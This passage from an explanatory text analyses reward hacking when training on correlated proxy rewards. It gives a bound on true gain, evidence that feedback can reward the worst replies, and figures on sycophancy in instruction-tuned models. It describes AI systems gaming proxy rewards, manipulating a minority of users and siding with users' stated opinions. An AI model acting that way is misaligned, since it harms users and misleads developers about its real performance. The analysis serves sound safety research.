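$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{c}\left(\text{measured gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,D_{\chi^2}}\right)$$

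The subtracted term is the most the policy could have gained from the part of the measured reward that is uncorrelated with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives a corresponding penalty strength proportional to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. With $c=0.8$ and a divergence of 1, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of about 0.38. With $c=0.3$, the measured gain would have to exceed 0.95 to guarantee any true gain. The largest gain possible at that divergence is 1, so when ratings are a poor guide to users' interests, it is safest to train on them very little.

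User feedback can break the assumption. Among failed bookings, customers most like the replies that serve them worst, so the correlation between feedback and true reward is negative. The correlation can also differ between goals. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts correlated positively with helpfulness but negatively with safety. The guarantee also covers only the average true reward, which could still rise if a chatbot served 98% of its users better and manipulated the other 2%.

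In several standard environments for studying reward hacking, *Correlated Proxies* found that occupancy penalties led to higher true reward than penalties on single actions. In some of them, it was difficult to set an action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a meaningful improvement over the starting policy.

A developer who wanted to use feedback to make a chatbot less sycophantic would face the same conflict. After instruction fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues' models sided with the user's stated opinion 80% to 92% of the time. Reducing the share of sycophantic answers from 90% to 50% requires 0.51 units of KL divergence, the same as raising it from 10% to 50%.
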